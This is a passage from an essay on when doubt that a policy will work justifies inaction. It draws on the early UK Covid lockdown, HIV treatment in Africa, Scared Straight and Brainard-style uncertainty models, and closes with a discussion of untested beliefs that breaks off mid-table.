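*Coronavirus*, a joint report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee and the health committee, reviewed these decisions in October 2021. It found that the gradual approach was a deliberate policy, which scientific advisers proposed and ministers accepted. It called the policy "fatalistic" and criticised the advisers and the government for groupthink. It also reported a widespread view at the time that the public would not accept a long lockdown.

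Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, expressed that view at a press conference on 12 March. He said behavioural science confirmed what was probably common sense to his audience, that people start with good intentions and then their enthusiasm flags. This became known as "behavioural fatigue". Robert West, a psychologist on SAGE's behavioural science subgroup, later told the BBC that the idea had not come from the subgroup and that the term did not exist in the scientific literature, as The Independent reported in *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’*. The Behavioural Insights Team, a company that began as a unit inside the British government, says in its own account that it was fairly confident people would encourage one another to comply. It also repeats the psychologist Stephen Reicher's point that people who find something tiring don't necessarily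 stop doing it. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the report of the public inquiry she chaired, cites the advice on fatigue as an example of advice for which nobody was clearly accountable.

The government responded with delay and weaker measures. On 12 March it asked people with symptoms to stay at home for a week. On 16 March it advised everyone to avoid unnecessary contact, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown. Fear of fatigue is an unusual kind of futility belief, because people who want to save restrictions for the peak must think that restrictions work. They recommend waiting because they think restrictions work only for a limited time.

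It is harder to say how much of the delay these beliefs caused. One witness told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) in writing that fear of fatigue had caused the initial delay. The inquiry itself put more weight on ignorance of the danger. According to its *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, Britain tested so few people that officials did not realise how far the virus had spread, and by 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than they had thought. An official who believes he has another three weeks will wait even if he is sure that lockdowns work. Pym, in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*, reports a further finding that Whitty did not want Britain to be the first country to give up on containing the virus and preferred to wait for the World Health Organization. Not everyone close to the government was content to wait. A lawyer for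 the inquiry, questioning Whitty in November 2023, said that the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson had emailed a paper on the timing of restrictions to an adviser in the prime minister's office on 10 March and was keen for the prime minister to see it.

The government's response to the next wave also suggests that fatigue was only part of the explanation. Infections rose again in the autumn of 2020, and the inquiry found that the British government, despite warnings, acted too late and imposed weak restrictions. By then ministers had seen a lockdown bring infections down and most people obey it. If the main obstacle in March had been a belief that restrictions could not work or would not last, they should have moved faster the second time. Some may still have thought that a lockdown only postpones infections, and all of them had a better idea of the harm it does.

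The inquiry concluded that the lockdown should have begun a week earlier, and that this would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020. Tanner (2025), in *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds*, puts the reduction at 48 percent. The numbers match a model that Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London published in 2021, in which an earlier lockdown lowered deaths in the first wave from 48,600 to 25,600. The range for the lower figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so the number of lives saved could have been between about 10,000 and 33,000. Such a model relies on the assumption that an earlier lockdown would have reduced contact between people as much as the real one did, though people might have been less willing to stay at home when fewer were dying. The count also stops on 1 July, and some people who avoided infection in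 the spring would have caught the virus in the winter.

The statistician Simon Wood made a more basic criticism. He inferred from the dates of deaths that new infections were probably already falling before 23 March. If so, the voluntary measures of the preceding week had already reduced transmission substantially, and moving the legal order forward would have saved fewer lives than the model implies. But this does not support the original doubts, because if Wood is right, people changed their behaviour substantially when the government had only asked them to, and asking earlier would have helped. In the inquiry's view, earlier restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or even unnecessary.

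Anna Petherick and colleagues studied surveys from 14 countries in 2021 and found that physical distancing declined somewhat as the pandemic went on, while mask-wearing increased. The officials of March 2020 were right that people would tire, but they greatly overestimated how much.

### HIV treatment in Africa

In 2001 roughly 25 million people in sub-Saharan Africa were living with HIV, the virus that causes AIDS. Since 1996 doctors in rich countries had been able to keep patients alive with a combination of antiretroviral drugs. At the time, patients had to take several pills at set hours every day for life. Hardly anyone in Africa received the drugs.

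Andrew Natsios, who ran the US government's foreign aid agency, did not deny the danger but opposed spending large sums on the drugs. He told the Boston Globe in June 2001 that the drugs had to be taken at fixed times and that many Africans had "never seen a clock or a watch". He also thought Africa lacked the roads, doctors and clinics to distribute them, and wanted the money to go to prevention.

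When a patient keeps missing doses, the virus can multiply and become resistant, and the patient can then pass on a strain that the drugs no longer control. Anthony Harries and colleagues, who worked in Malawi, warned in The Lancet in 2001 of "antiretroviral anarchy" if the drugs reached Africa without supervision. They proposed delivering the drugs through the kind of closely supervised programme that already treated tuberculosis, rather than withholding them. Natsios shared their worry about missed doses but made a very different recommendation.

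Others doubted that treatment was worth its cost. In 2002 Elliot Marseille and colleagues estimated that a dollar spent on preventing HIV in Africa bought at least 28 times as much health as a dollar spent on treatment. This argument was much stronger than the one about clocks, and it did not depend on how patients would take their pills. But it did depend on the price of the drugs, which was falling fast. A year's supply for one patient had cost more than $10,000, and in February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered it to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350.

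When Natsios spoke, there was almost no African evidence on adherence, or how closely patients keep to the schedule, but the small pilot programmes that existed were encouraging. Better studies soon followed. Catherine Orrell and colleagues followed 289 poor patients in Cape Town and reported in 2003 that they typically took more than 90 percent of their doses. After 48 weeks the drugs had suppressed the virus in about 71 percent of them. In 2006 Edward Mills and colleagues combined 27 African studies with 31 from North America and found adequate adherence in 77 percent of the African patients and 55 percent of the North American ones. The comparison is rough, because the studies defined "adequate" differently and the first African clinics tended to accept motivated patients. But the bias would have to be very large for the true figures to support what Natsios had said.

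In January 2003 President George W. Bush asked Congress for $15 billion over five years to fight AIDS abroad. He said that more than four million Africans needed AIDS drugs immediately and only 50,000 were getting them. His proposal became the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief. Eran Bendavid and colleagues later compared the African countries where the programme concentrated its work with others where it did not. Between 2004 and 2008 the odds of an adult dying were about 16 percent lower in the countries it concentrated on, which they estimated meant about 740,000 fewer deaths.

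Two of the earlier worries had some basis, though neither problem came close to cancelling the benefit. Sydney Rosen and colleagues reviewed African programmes in 2007 and found that only about 60 percent of patients were still in treatment after two years, because many had died or stopped coming. Resistance to one important class of drugs also became common enough in several African countries during the 2010s that health ministries switched to a newer drug.

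Natsios's remark is the most quoted part of this story, but it may have had little effect. He was still head of the aid agency when American policy changed. Bush explained that the price of the drugs had fallen from $12,000 a year to under $300, which made treatment affordable. Price, the state of African clinics and doubts about patients all kept the drugs out of Africa. These reasons cannot be fully separated, because a donor who expects patients to waste half their pills will also see the pills as twice as expensive. South Africa's delay under President Thabo Mbeki was different because Mbeki questioned whether HIV caused AIDS at all, and so disputed the danger as well as the remedy.

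### Scared Straight

In the late 1970s, prisoners serving long sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey began meeting groups of teenagers who had been in trouble or seemed likely to be. The prisoners shouted at them and described assault and rape in prison to frighten them away from crime. A television documentary about the visits, *Scared Straight!*, won an Academy Award in 1979. Its makers claimed that nearly all the teenagers had since stayed out of trouble, and dozens of states copied the idea.

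The claim had no comparison group, and many of those teenagers would have stayed out of trouble anyway. James Finckenauer, a criminologist at Rutgers University, followed 81 young people, only some of whom visited Rahway. Within six months, 41 percent of the visitors had committed a new offence, compared with 11 percent of the others. The agencies involved had not followed his plan for random assignment, so the study was not conclusive on its own. But its result was consistent with an earlier trial in Michigan, where officials found in 1967 that 43 percent of the boys who toured a prison reoffended, compared with 17 percent of those who did not.

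Anthony Petrosino and colleagues gathered all the randomised or nearly randomised trials of such visits, first in 2002 and again in 2013. They found nine, with 946 participants in total. In the seven whose results could be combined, the visits raised the odds of offending by about 68 percent, with a plausible range from 20 percent to 136 percent. If 30 percent of a group would otherwise have offended, about 42 percent would offend after a visit. The trials were small, American and all completed by 1992, and nobody knows why the visits backfire. Perhaps they introduce teenagers at risk to one another, or some teenagers take the shouting as a challenge. Even so, the direction of the result is unusually consistent for research on crime. The visits were therefore harmful, not just ineffective, and doing nothing would have been better for the teenagers.

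Many prisons and police forces continued the visits anyway. In 2011, when evidence against the visits had been available for decades, a cable channel launched a series called *Beyond Scared Straight*, which ran for several years. Two US Justice Department officials responded with a newspaper article that called the visits ineffective and potentially harmful, and California and Rhode Island suspended their programmes.

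This failure also affected opinion about other programmes. *Criminology*, an opinion article in the Washington Post, cites the repeated studies against Scared Straight and argues that spectacular failures are the biggest obstacle to a fair hearing for rehabilitation. Yet an afternoon's prison visit has little in common with months of job training or therapy, so its failure is a poor reason to expect those programmes to fail.

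### How the four doubts compare

The doubt about Scared Straight had the best evidence, because several trials had measured the outcome that mattered and found that the programme did harm. Martinson had far more studies, but many were too weak to show whether a programme had failed. British officials relied on a plan for a different virus and a plausible guess about human nature. The claim that African patients could not follow a treatment schedule had almost no evidence, although the fear of drug resistance and the argument about cost were serious.

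Decision-makers did nearly the reverse of what this evidence warranted, which was to stop the prison visits first and hesitate longest before withholding HIV drugs. The sacrifice each measure required probably explains their choices better than the evidence does. Prison visits were cheap, made good television and pleased people who wanted to be tough on young offenders, so officials had little reason to listen to doubts. A lockdown or a treatment programme for millions of people demanded a great deal, so even weakly supported doubts influenced decisions. Sentencing reform falls somewhere in between, because a popular alternative was already available when Martinson published.

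From their own point of view, none of these decision-makers simply did nothing. American legislators switched to longer sentences, the British government delayed, and Natsios wanted to spend the money on prevention. But whether Natsios's choice counts as switching depends on whose danger we consider. Prevention protects people who are not yet infected. It was no substitute for treatment for someone who already had HIV in 2001, so from that person's point of view, a donor who chose prevention was doing nothing.

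The doubts also differed in how easily someone could have tested them. A clinic with a few hundred patients was enough to show that poor South Africans would take their pills, and it put few people at risk. Britain could find out whether its public would tolerate a lockdown only by imposing one, although it could have looked more closely at the countries that already had. Like the Fed's failures, these four cases are well known partly for their mistakes, so they are a poor guide to how common such mistakes are.

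## When is doing nothing the right response to doubt?

A measure can be worth adopting even when decision-makers have good reason to doubt it. The simplest test is to multiply the harm by how much the measure would reduce its probability, then compare the result with the cost. Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm and a measure against it costs 1 unit. The measure breaks even if it lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, because 0.1 percent of 1,000 is 1. Decision-makers could reasonably consider a reduction from 10 percent to 9.8 percent small, but its expected benefit is 2 units, twice the measure's cost.

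The same arithmetic applies to a measure that will probably fail. An official might estimate a 90 percent chance that it does nothing and a 10 percent chance that it lowers the risk by 2 points. The average reduction is 0.2 points, so the measure is again worth taking. But if the chance that it does nothing is 80 percent, and there is also a 10 percent chance that it raises the risk by 2 points, the possible benefit and harm cancel out and the measure isn't worth even one unit. Whether to act therefore depends not only on how likely the measure is to fail, but also on the size of the harm, the chance of a backfire and the cost, including whatever else the money could have achieved.

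Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, applies this reasoning to advanced AI. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's national income per head. If the danger falls within the next twenty years, that could justify spending 5 percent of national income a year to avoid it, assuming the spending removes the whole risk. If it removed only a tenth, it would justify about half a percent. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

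A huge harm can make this test too easy to pass. If a disaster would do a billion times as much harm as a measure costs, the measure needs to lower the risk by only one in a billion, and nobody can tell a reduction that small from no effect or a slight increase in risk. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley discuss a related problem: arguments that count all future generations imply that people today should reduce the risk of extinction even if this requires extreme sacrifices. They think governments should rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead, which they think already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1 percent of national income a year on AI risk was worthwhile even without counting future generations. But both arguments need measures whose effect is large enough to estimate.

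### How much to use a tool of uncertain strength

Interest rates and restrictions on social contact can be set at different levels, so decision-makers have to choose how far to go as well as whether to act. The economist Brainard (1967) analysed how the best level changes when nobody knows exactly how strong a policy's effect will be, in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*.

Suppose a central bank wants to raise output by 10 units and can buy bonds to do it. If it buys an amount x, output changes by

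y = a·x + noise

Here y is the change in output, and a is the tool's strength, meaning how much each unit of purchases adds to output. The noise is everything else that moves output. It averages zero and is unrelated to a. The bank wants y to equal a target y*, here 10, but it doesn't know a. Its average estimate of a is m, and the variance v measures how uncertain that estimate is. Purchases may also do damage, perhaps by feeding a bubble, and the damage is k·x², so that doubling the dose quadruples it. (Brainard's basic problem has no such damage, but including it lets the same formula cover costly tools.)

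The bank wants to keep the squared miss, (y − y*)², and the damage as small as possible. Averaged over everything it doesn't know, the total is

(m·x − y*)² + v·x² + k·x² + the variance of the noise

The first term is the miss the bank expects, squared. The second is there because an error about the tool's strength matters more the more of the tool the bank uses. The last term is the same whatever the bank does, so it has no bearing on the choice. Uncertainty about the tool, v, enters in exactly the same way as damage from the tool, k. The total is smallest when a little more of the tool would add as much through v and k as it takes off the expected miss, which happens when m·(y* − m·x) = (v + k)·x. Solving for x gives the best dose:

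x = m·y* / (m² + v + k)

With a target of 10, the best doses are as follows.

| Average strength (m) | Best dose if v + k = 1 | Best dose if v + k = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 1.9 | 50 |

If the tool is free, harmless and of known strength, a weaker tool calls for a larger dose, just as a weak painkiller calls for more tablets. Weakness becomes a reason to use less only when using the tool is costly or its effect is uncertain, and even then only once the tool is weak enough. In the middle column, the dose rises as the strength falls from 2 to 1 and shrinks only after that. The Fed officials who called their tools both weak and costly therefore reasoned correctly from mistaken premises.

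In this model, the best dose is zero only if the expected effect is zero. But many measures also have a starting cost that doesn't depend on the dose, such as the cost of setting up an agency or passing a law. At a strength of 0.2 and with v + k = 1, the best dose lowers the bank's total loss from 100 to about 96, ignoring the noise, so a starting cost of 5 would make it better to do nothing. At a strength of 1, the best dose halves the loss to 50, and acting would still be much better than doing nothing with the same starting cost.

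Williams (2013), in *A Defense of Moderation in Monetary Policy*, calculated how much caution uncertainty about a tool's strength justifies by itself, leaving out any damage the tool might do. The answer depends on how large the estimated effect is compared with its standard deviation, the usual measure of how far off the estimate might be. If the two are equal, the central bank should respond to a fall in demand half as strongly as it would if it knew the tool's strength. If the estimate is twice the standard deviation, the bank should respond 80 percent as strongly. Williams, then head of the San Francisco Reserve Bank, was answering critics who thought the Fed too timid, so he had a reason to defend moderation. He still concluded that "uncertainty does not imply inaction" and that the response called for at the time was strong.

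Williams also modelled a central bank with two tools, and found that it should rely on interest rates, whose effects it knows better, and buy bonds only once rates can fall no further. That ordering depends on his assumption that both tools work through the same channel, so any error about the channel affects both. If the errors are unrelated, Brainard's reasoning favours using some of each tool, for the same reason that investors hold more than one share.

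Brainard's bank minimises its average loss. *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) also considers policymakers who want the best guarantee against the worst case, and finds that they should do nothing if they have several targets and can't narrow down their tool's effects in advance. A change in interest rates might move unemployment towards its target but push inflation just as far away from its own, in which case a change of any size makes the total miss larger. Noisy estimates can't rule this out, so only doing nothing guarantees that things won't get worse.

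Montiel Olea and his co-authors nevertheless recommend Brainard's cautious approach. With a single tool, its worst case is only about 10.4 percent worse than doing nothing, and it does far better when the tool helps. This figure comes partly from a numerical search, but they can prove a limit of about 17 percent. They warn against treating the estimate as exact. A policymaker who does this and gets an estimate close to zero will conclude that an enormous dose is necessary, like the 50 units in the table. In their simplest example, where the true effect is as large as the standard deviation of the estimate, this approach does worse than doing nothing 31 percent of the time.

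In their model, doing nothing is safe only in the sense that the resulting loss doesn't depend on how the tool works. That loss may be very large, and a policymaker who does nothing is certain to suffer all of it.

### When uncertainty is a reason to do more

Central bankers often cite Brainard to justify caution. Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, said that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps" (quoted in VoxEU's *Monetary policy in times of uncertainty*). This makes sense if the only danger comes from acting, but inaction may also be dangerous.

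Brainard's formula treats falling short of the target by 3 units as exactly as bad as overshooting it by 3, which is wrong for many dangers. Suppose a tool's strength is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, and the target is again 10. The average strength is 1 and the variance is 0.25, so if missing the target is the only cost, Brainard's formula gives a dose of 8. Now suppose that falling short causes a disaster that costs 1,000, overshooting does no harm, and each unit of the tool costs 1. A dose of 20 reaches the target even if the tool is weak, and costs 20. A dose of 10, which would be right if the strength were certainly 1, leaves an even chance of disaster and has an expected cost of 510. Uncertainty therefore doubles the best dose from 10 to 20. Engineers likewise choose a thicker cable when they are unsure how strong it is. Kohn's risk management rests on the same reasoning.

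The Fed faced a milder version of this problem when its interest rate was near zero. It had plenty of room to raise the rate but hardly any to cut it, so greater uncertainty called for more stimulus. Evans, Fisher and colleagues (2015), economists at the Chicago Fed, found in simulations that the risk of returning to zero justified waiting two to three quarters longer before the first increase, provided the Fed was ready to raise rates quickly once that risk fell.

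Thresholds cause another difficulty, because a measure applied at half strength may achieve much less than half the effect. Suppose each person with a virus infects three others. Restrictions that cut this by 70 percent, to 0.9, shrink the outbreak, but restrictions that cut it by half, to 1.5, only slow its growth. Officials who choose the weaker version because they are unsure about the restrictions may cause most of the disruption of the stronger version and still have a growing epidemic.

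Brainard's formula also covers a single decision, whereas a real central bank can usually act again if its first response was too small. Later action can't undo permanent harm, so there is a good case for acting early and relaxing later if the measure is easy to reverse. Uncertainty favours waiting when the measure is permanent and the harm is not. Often both are partly irreversible. A government can lift a lockdown, but it can't give children back the months of school they missed or bring back people who died while it waited to act.

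Even within monetary policy, economists disagree about whether uncertainty justifies weaker or stronger action. Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, surveys the work since Brainard and finds the issue unsettled. Brainard's case for caution holds when the tool's strength is uncertain and unrelated to the other shocks hitting the economy. Ulf Söderström showed in 2002 that the conclusion can reverse if the bank is unsure how long a burst of inflation will last. Any inflation the bank doesn't counter might fade or persist, so the uncertainty grows with the amount of inflation remaining rather than with the strength of the bank's response, and the bank can reduce that uncertainty by acting more strongly.

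Some economists look for policies that would work tolerably well even if their model of the economy were somewhat wrong, and these have mostly turned out to be more aggressive than usual. Alexei Onatski and Noah Williams suspected that this came from how researchers had described the uncertainty. Economists also dispute how much the kind of uncertainty Brainard studied should weaken a policy response. Vansteenberghe reports that Arturo Estrella and Frederic Mishkin found it justified a reduction of only 2.5 percent in a small model. To justify doing almost nothing by citing Brainard, an official would need a tool whose effects were extremely uncertain or one that was very costly.

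Caution can also backfire when other people anticipate it. In *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy*, Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2020) accept that it is generally wise to do less under uncertainty, but think this principle misleads central banks. If firms and workers know that the central bank will respond weakly to inflation, they expect more of it and set prices and wages accordingly, which raises inflation further. According to the Banque de France, in the simplest version of their model the central bank ends up raising rates as much as it would have without the caution, and inflation ends up further from the target. If people take time to understand the shock, the central bank can be cautious at first but must eventually catch up.

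### When others take up what one party gives up

Displacement makes a measure's effect depend on what other people do, as well as on the tool and the problem. Suppose a company would lose 8 by giving up some dangerous work, and that this would avert harm worth 20 if nobody else did the work instead. If competitors take up half of it, the company still averts harm worth 10, which is more than its loss. It breaks even if they take up 60 percent, because it then averts harm worth 8. If they take up 90 percent, the company loses 8 to avert harm worth 2.

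The limit is lower if the competitors are less careful. If the same work does one and a half times as much harm when they do it, restraint is worthwhile only if they take up less than 40 percent of the work the company declines. If they take up more than two thirds, the company's restraint increases the total harm.

If, however, all the companies that could do the work agree to give it up, none of it moves to a competitor, and each company's restraint prevents harm worth 20 at a cost of 8. Believing in displacement is therefore a reason not to act alone, but also a reason to want an agreement or a law. Someone who cites displacement as a reason to oppose collective restraint as well has misunderstood the argument, unless they also think that companies couldn't reach an agreement or would cheat.

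An agreement can be worthwhile without including every company. Suppose that if one company stopped alone, competitors would take up 90 percent of its work, and that the companies willing to sign an agreement account for two thirds of that. If the companies outside the agreement take up no more than they would have without it, displacement falls to 30 percent. Each signatory then averts harm worth 14 and still gives up 8.

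Acting alone can be worthwhile even with heavy displacement if it makes an agreement more likely. At 90 percent displacement, the company loses 6 by stopping. But if ten such companies reached a full agreement, the net gain would be 12 for each, or 120 in all. Stopping alone would therefore be worth the loss if it raised the chance of that agreement by more than 5 percentage points. In other cases it could lower the chance, for instance if a company that falls behind loses its influence over the others.

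These sums count harm to everyone, not just to the company. A company that bears only a tenth of the harm saves itself 2 by averting 20, so a selfish company would refuse to pay 8 even if no competitor took up any of the work. It might well say that acting alone is pointless, but it would be refusing because others would receive most of the benefit, not because it thinks acting would be futile. Evidence that competitors would hold back too wouldn't change its decision. An agreement could, because the company would then gain from the others' restraint as well as its own.

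### Treating an imperfect measure as worthless

People sometimes reject a measure because it wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the risk of a disaster is 10 percent and each of two measures would remove 30 percent of whatever risk remains. The first lowers the risk to 7 percent and the second to 4.9 percent, about half the original risk. Someone who rejects both because neither would prevent the disaster leaves the risk at 10 percent. If the disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, the first measure reduces the expected harm by 30 units and the second by another 21, far more than the 1 unit that the measure at the start of this section cost.

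The calculation assumes that the second measure works as well after the first as it would alone. If both fail in the same circumstances, the second may add little, as when two safety tests miss the same fault. A sound objection to some partial measures is that they take money or political support away from a better one, as Chater and Loewenstein fear that reminders and labels do. But this objection applies only if people would otherwise adopt the better measure.

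Thresholds make the mistake worse, because two measures can each look like a failure alone and still succeed together. Suppose again that each patient passes a virus to three others, and that masks and working from home each cut transmission by 45 percent. With either measure alone, each patient infects 1.65 others and the outbreak grows. With both, each patient infects about 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. A government that tried masks, dropped them when cases kept rising, and then asked people to work from home would conclude that neither measure works.

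## Why can a mistaken belief that a measure fails last for years?

Officials who are sure that a measure will fail usually don't try it, so they don't get the evidence that could change their minds. Their doubt is then a *self-confirming belief*, one that prevents the action that could have shown it to be false. A government that tries masks and then drops them has at least collected some evidence, even if it misreads it.

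### What a trial is worth

Economists study this problem with the *two-armed bandit*, named after an old term for a slot machine. A gambler knows what one machine pays on average and must decide whether to spend money learning what another pays. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applies the idea to a seller who doesn't know how customers would respond to a different price.

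Suppose a city gets a benefit of 0.5 per round without a safety measure. Officials think there is a 30 percent chance that the measure works, in which case it would yield 1 every round, and a 70 percent chance that it would yield nothing. They could find out which is true by running one trial.

Officials who look only one round ahead compare the expected payoff of 0.3 from trying the measure with the 0.5 they get now, so they never try it. Officials who look further ahead also expect to lose 0.2 in the first round, but they would then keep the measure if it worked and drop it if it didn't. That yields an average of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 in each later round, or 0.15 more than they get now. They therefore expect to gain from trying the measure if they have at least three rounds, including the trial.

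| Rounds | Total without trying | Average total with a trial in the first round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.15 |

With more rounds, a trial is worthwhile even for people with much stronger doubts. If p is the chance that the measure works, a trial loses 0.5 − p in the first round and gains 0.5p in each later one. With n rounds in total, it is worthwhile when p is above 1/(n + 1), so with ten rounds any chance above one in eleven is enough. A minister who expects to leave office after two rounds would need a chance of more than one in three.

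The officials who never try the measure still put its chance of working at 30 percent after 200 rounds. That estimate may be reasonable, and in seven out of ten such cases the measure would fail. Without a trial, a correct doubt lasts as long as a mistaken one, so how long officials have held a doubt is not evidence of whether it is correct.

### Bad luck and small trials

Real trials rarely settle a question at once, and a good measure can do badly at first by chance. Mark Twain wrote that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the *hot stove effect* and proposed it as an explanation of why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. Anyone who repeats what went well and avoids what went badly will look cautious, even if they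 don't dislike risk or change.

Suppose 100 cities try a measure that works, but the first results look bad in 40 of them. Those 40 drop it and learn nothing more. If the measure were useless and the first results looked good in 40 cities, those cities would carry on and later results would correct them. Mistaken pessimism therefore lasts longer than mistaken optimism, and opinion across the cities drifts towards pessimism. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to people who choose a doubted option less often instead of abandoning it. They still gather less evidence about the options they underrate, so the bias remains.

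A trial can also be too small to show whether a measure works. Suppose a measure cuts the rate of some incident from 10 percent to 5 percent, and researchers compare 100 cases with the measure to 100 without it. On average they will see 5 fewer incidents with the measure, but chance typically moves that difference by about 3.7 in either direction. Researchers usually accept an effect as real only if chance alone would produce such a large difference less than 5 percent of the time. Here that requires a difference of more than 7 incidents, which they will see only about 27 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, they would need about 435 cases in each group.

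Roughly three out of four such trials will therefore fail to detect the effect of a measure that halves the number of incidents. One failed trial of this size should hardly change anyone's mind. An official who began with even odds that the measure either halves incidents or does nothing should still put the chance that it works at about 43 percent. Someone who sees three of four trials fail may conclude that the measure doesn't work, but combining all four would give about a 77 percent chance of detecting the effect. Martinson's review of prison programmes included many studies too weak to show whether the programmes worked.

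### Half-hearted and one-sided trials

People who doubt a measure tend to give it little money, staff or time, which makes it more likely to fail. If the measure in the last example ran at half strength and cut incidents only from 10 to 7.5 percent, the same trial would have about a 9 percent chance of detecting the benefit. The doubters could then cite a failure to detect it as a reason to spend even less.

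A large, careful trial can also mislead if it tests a measure on the wrong scale. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, Fudenberg and Levine (2009) imagine two countries that compete for a foreign company's investment by granting it monopolies. Each unit of investment is worth 1 to the country and 2 to the company under a monopoly, but 3 to the country and 1 to the company under competition, which raises the total from 3 to 4. But if only one country ends its monopolies, the company moves all its investment to the other, and the first country gets nothing.

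Economists who compare the countries one at a time will conclude that ending monopolies is disastrous. But if both countries ended them, the company would have nowhere better to go and would keep investing, and everyone would be better off overall. Collecting more data on countries that act alone would only make the economists more confident in the wrong answer. Similarly, if a frontier developer paused alone while its rivals took up the work, the result would provide little evidence about what a joint pause would achieve.

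The economists in this example can discover their mistake without a trial. If they know what the company earns, they can work out that it would rather invest under competition and get 1 than stay away and get nothing. Fudenberg and Levine therefore think that a sound understanding of causes can partly make up for missing experience. But that understanding is only as reliable as its assumptions about what others want, and a government may know much less about a rival's aims than these economists know about the company's profits.

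### A wrong theory that fits the data

The two countries are in what Fudenberg and Levine call a *self-confirming equilibrium*. Everyone does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything they observe. They are mistaken only about what would happen if they acted differently.

The economist Thomas Sargent used the idea to explain bad inflation policy. QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria* describes his version, in which a government fits a possibly wrong model of the *Phillips curve*, the relationship between inflation and unemployment, to data, and the model then matches the data. The government sees that unemployment is lower when inflation is unexpectedly high, and concludes that it can reduce unemployment by raising inflation. It doesn't realise that once people expect the inflation, unemployment is no lower than before. Because it never tries low inflation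 for long enough, it goes on believing that low inflation would raise unemployment.

Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with a numerical example. A policymaker values low unemployment at 2 and low inflation at 1, and unemployment will in fact be low whatever happens to inflation. Choosing low inflation would yield 3, but the policymaker thinks it would cause high unemployment and so yield only 1. The policymaker therefore chooses high inflation, which yields 2, as expected. (Fudenberg and Levine give this payoff as 1, but their numbers add up to 2.) The Fed made a similar mistake in 1930, when it took the low interest rates and weak borrowing of a slump as proof that credit was already easy.

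Laboratory games suggest that people can lose a lot by acting on beliefs they have not tested. In the *centipede game*, two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. Continuing doubles the total at stake, but a player who continues loses out if the other then stops. Fudenberg and Levine calculated that players who stopped too early lost seven times as much as other players gave away by being generous at the end. Those who stopped early never found out whether their partner would have continued. The games were short and gave players little time to experiment, so they are weak evidence about how much governments lose by acting on untested beliefs.

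Sargent's original trap doesn't fit American history very well, because it implies steadily high inflation, whereas US inflation rose by more than 9 percentage points between 1963 and 1981 and then fell quickly. Primiceri (2005), in *Why Inflation Rose and Fell*, instead modelled officials who keep learning but for a time learn the wrong lesson. Every quarter they re-estimate the natural rate of unemployment, how long inflation lasts once it has risen, and how much it falls when unemployment is above the natural rate, and then choose the policy that looks best.

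Primiceri gave these officials the beliefs someone could have formed in 1960 from data since 1948. They put the natural rate of unemployment at 4.7 percent, which was too low, and expected a burst of inflation to fade largely by itself, so they let inflation rise. When they finally allowed unemployment to go above their estimate of the natural rate, inflation hardly responded.

Suppose the true natural rate is 6 percent, officials think it is 4.5, and each point of unemployment above the natural rate lowers inflation by half a point a year. With unemployment at 6 percent, they expect inflation to fall by 0.75 points a year, but it doesn't fall. They could conclude that the natural rate is higher than they thought, or that unemployment doesn't affect inflation. The officials in Primiceri's model estimate the natural rate only from past unemployment, so they conclude mainly that unemployment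 has little effect. They then think that lowering inflation would take far more unemployment than it really would, so they put it off.

The same belief appears in documents from the time. In 1972 the president's annual economic report described a tendency to inflation that was "impervious to variations in the rate of unemployment". In 1978 the economist Arthur Okun surveyed leading economists' estimates and found that, on average, they thought lowering inflation by one point would mean losing 10 percent of a year's national output. The wage and price controls that began in August 1971 probably made the mistake harder to notice, because frozen prices show little about the effect of unemployment.

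The officials in Primiceri's model gradually correct their estimates as new data arrive. They also learn that inflation doesn't fade by itself, so even a small rise in their estimate of how well the tool works justifies a much stronger response. He ran 3,000 simulations starting in 1960, and they typically reproduced the long rise and rapid fall in inflation. When he gave the officials the correct estimate of how strongly unemployment affects inflation, the period of high inflation was shorter. The model shows that such a mistake could have lasted about as long as the real one did, but it doesn't show that Burns and his colleagues reasoned this way.

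### When false confidence is easier to correct

A false belief that a policy fails often goes uncorrected because nobody tries the policy. When people wrongly believe that a policy works, they often try it and find out that it doesn't. For example, the 1960s belief that accepting higher inflation could keep unemployment permanently low did not last past the 1970s, because officials acted on it and inflation kept rising.

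Fudenberg and Levine measured the difference in a version of the bandit problem. The existing policy yields 0 and a new one yields either 1 or −1 each round, so even a good policy sometimes has a bad result. The table gives the share of time that decision-makers spend on the better policy, with earlier rounds counting for more. "Patience" is how much they value the next round relative to the current one. The averages are for false doubt, and their signs are reversed for false confidence.

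| Average they expect | True average | Patience | Share under false doubt | Share under false confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0% | 10% |
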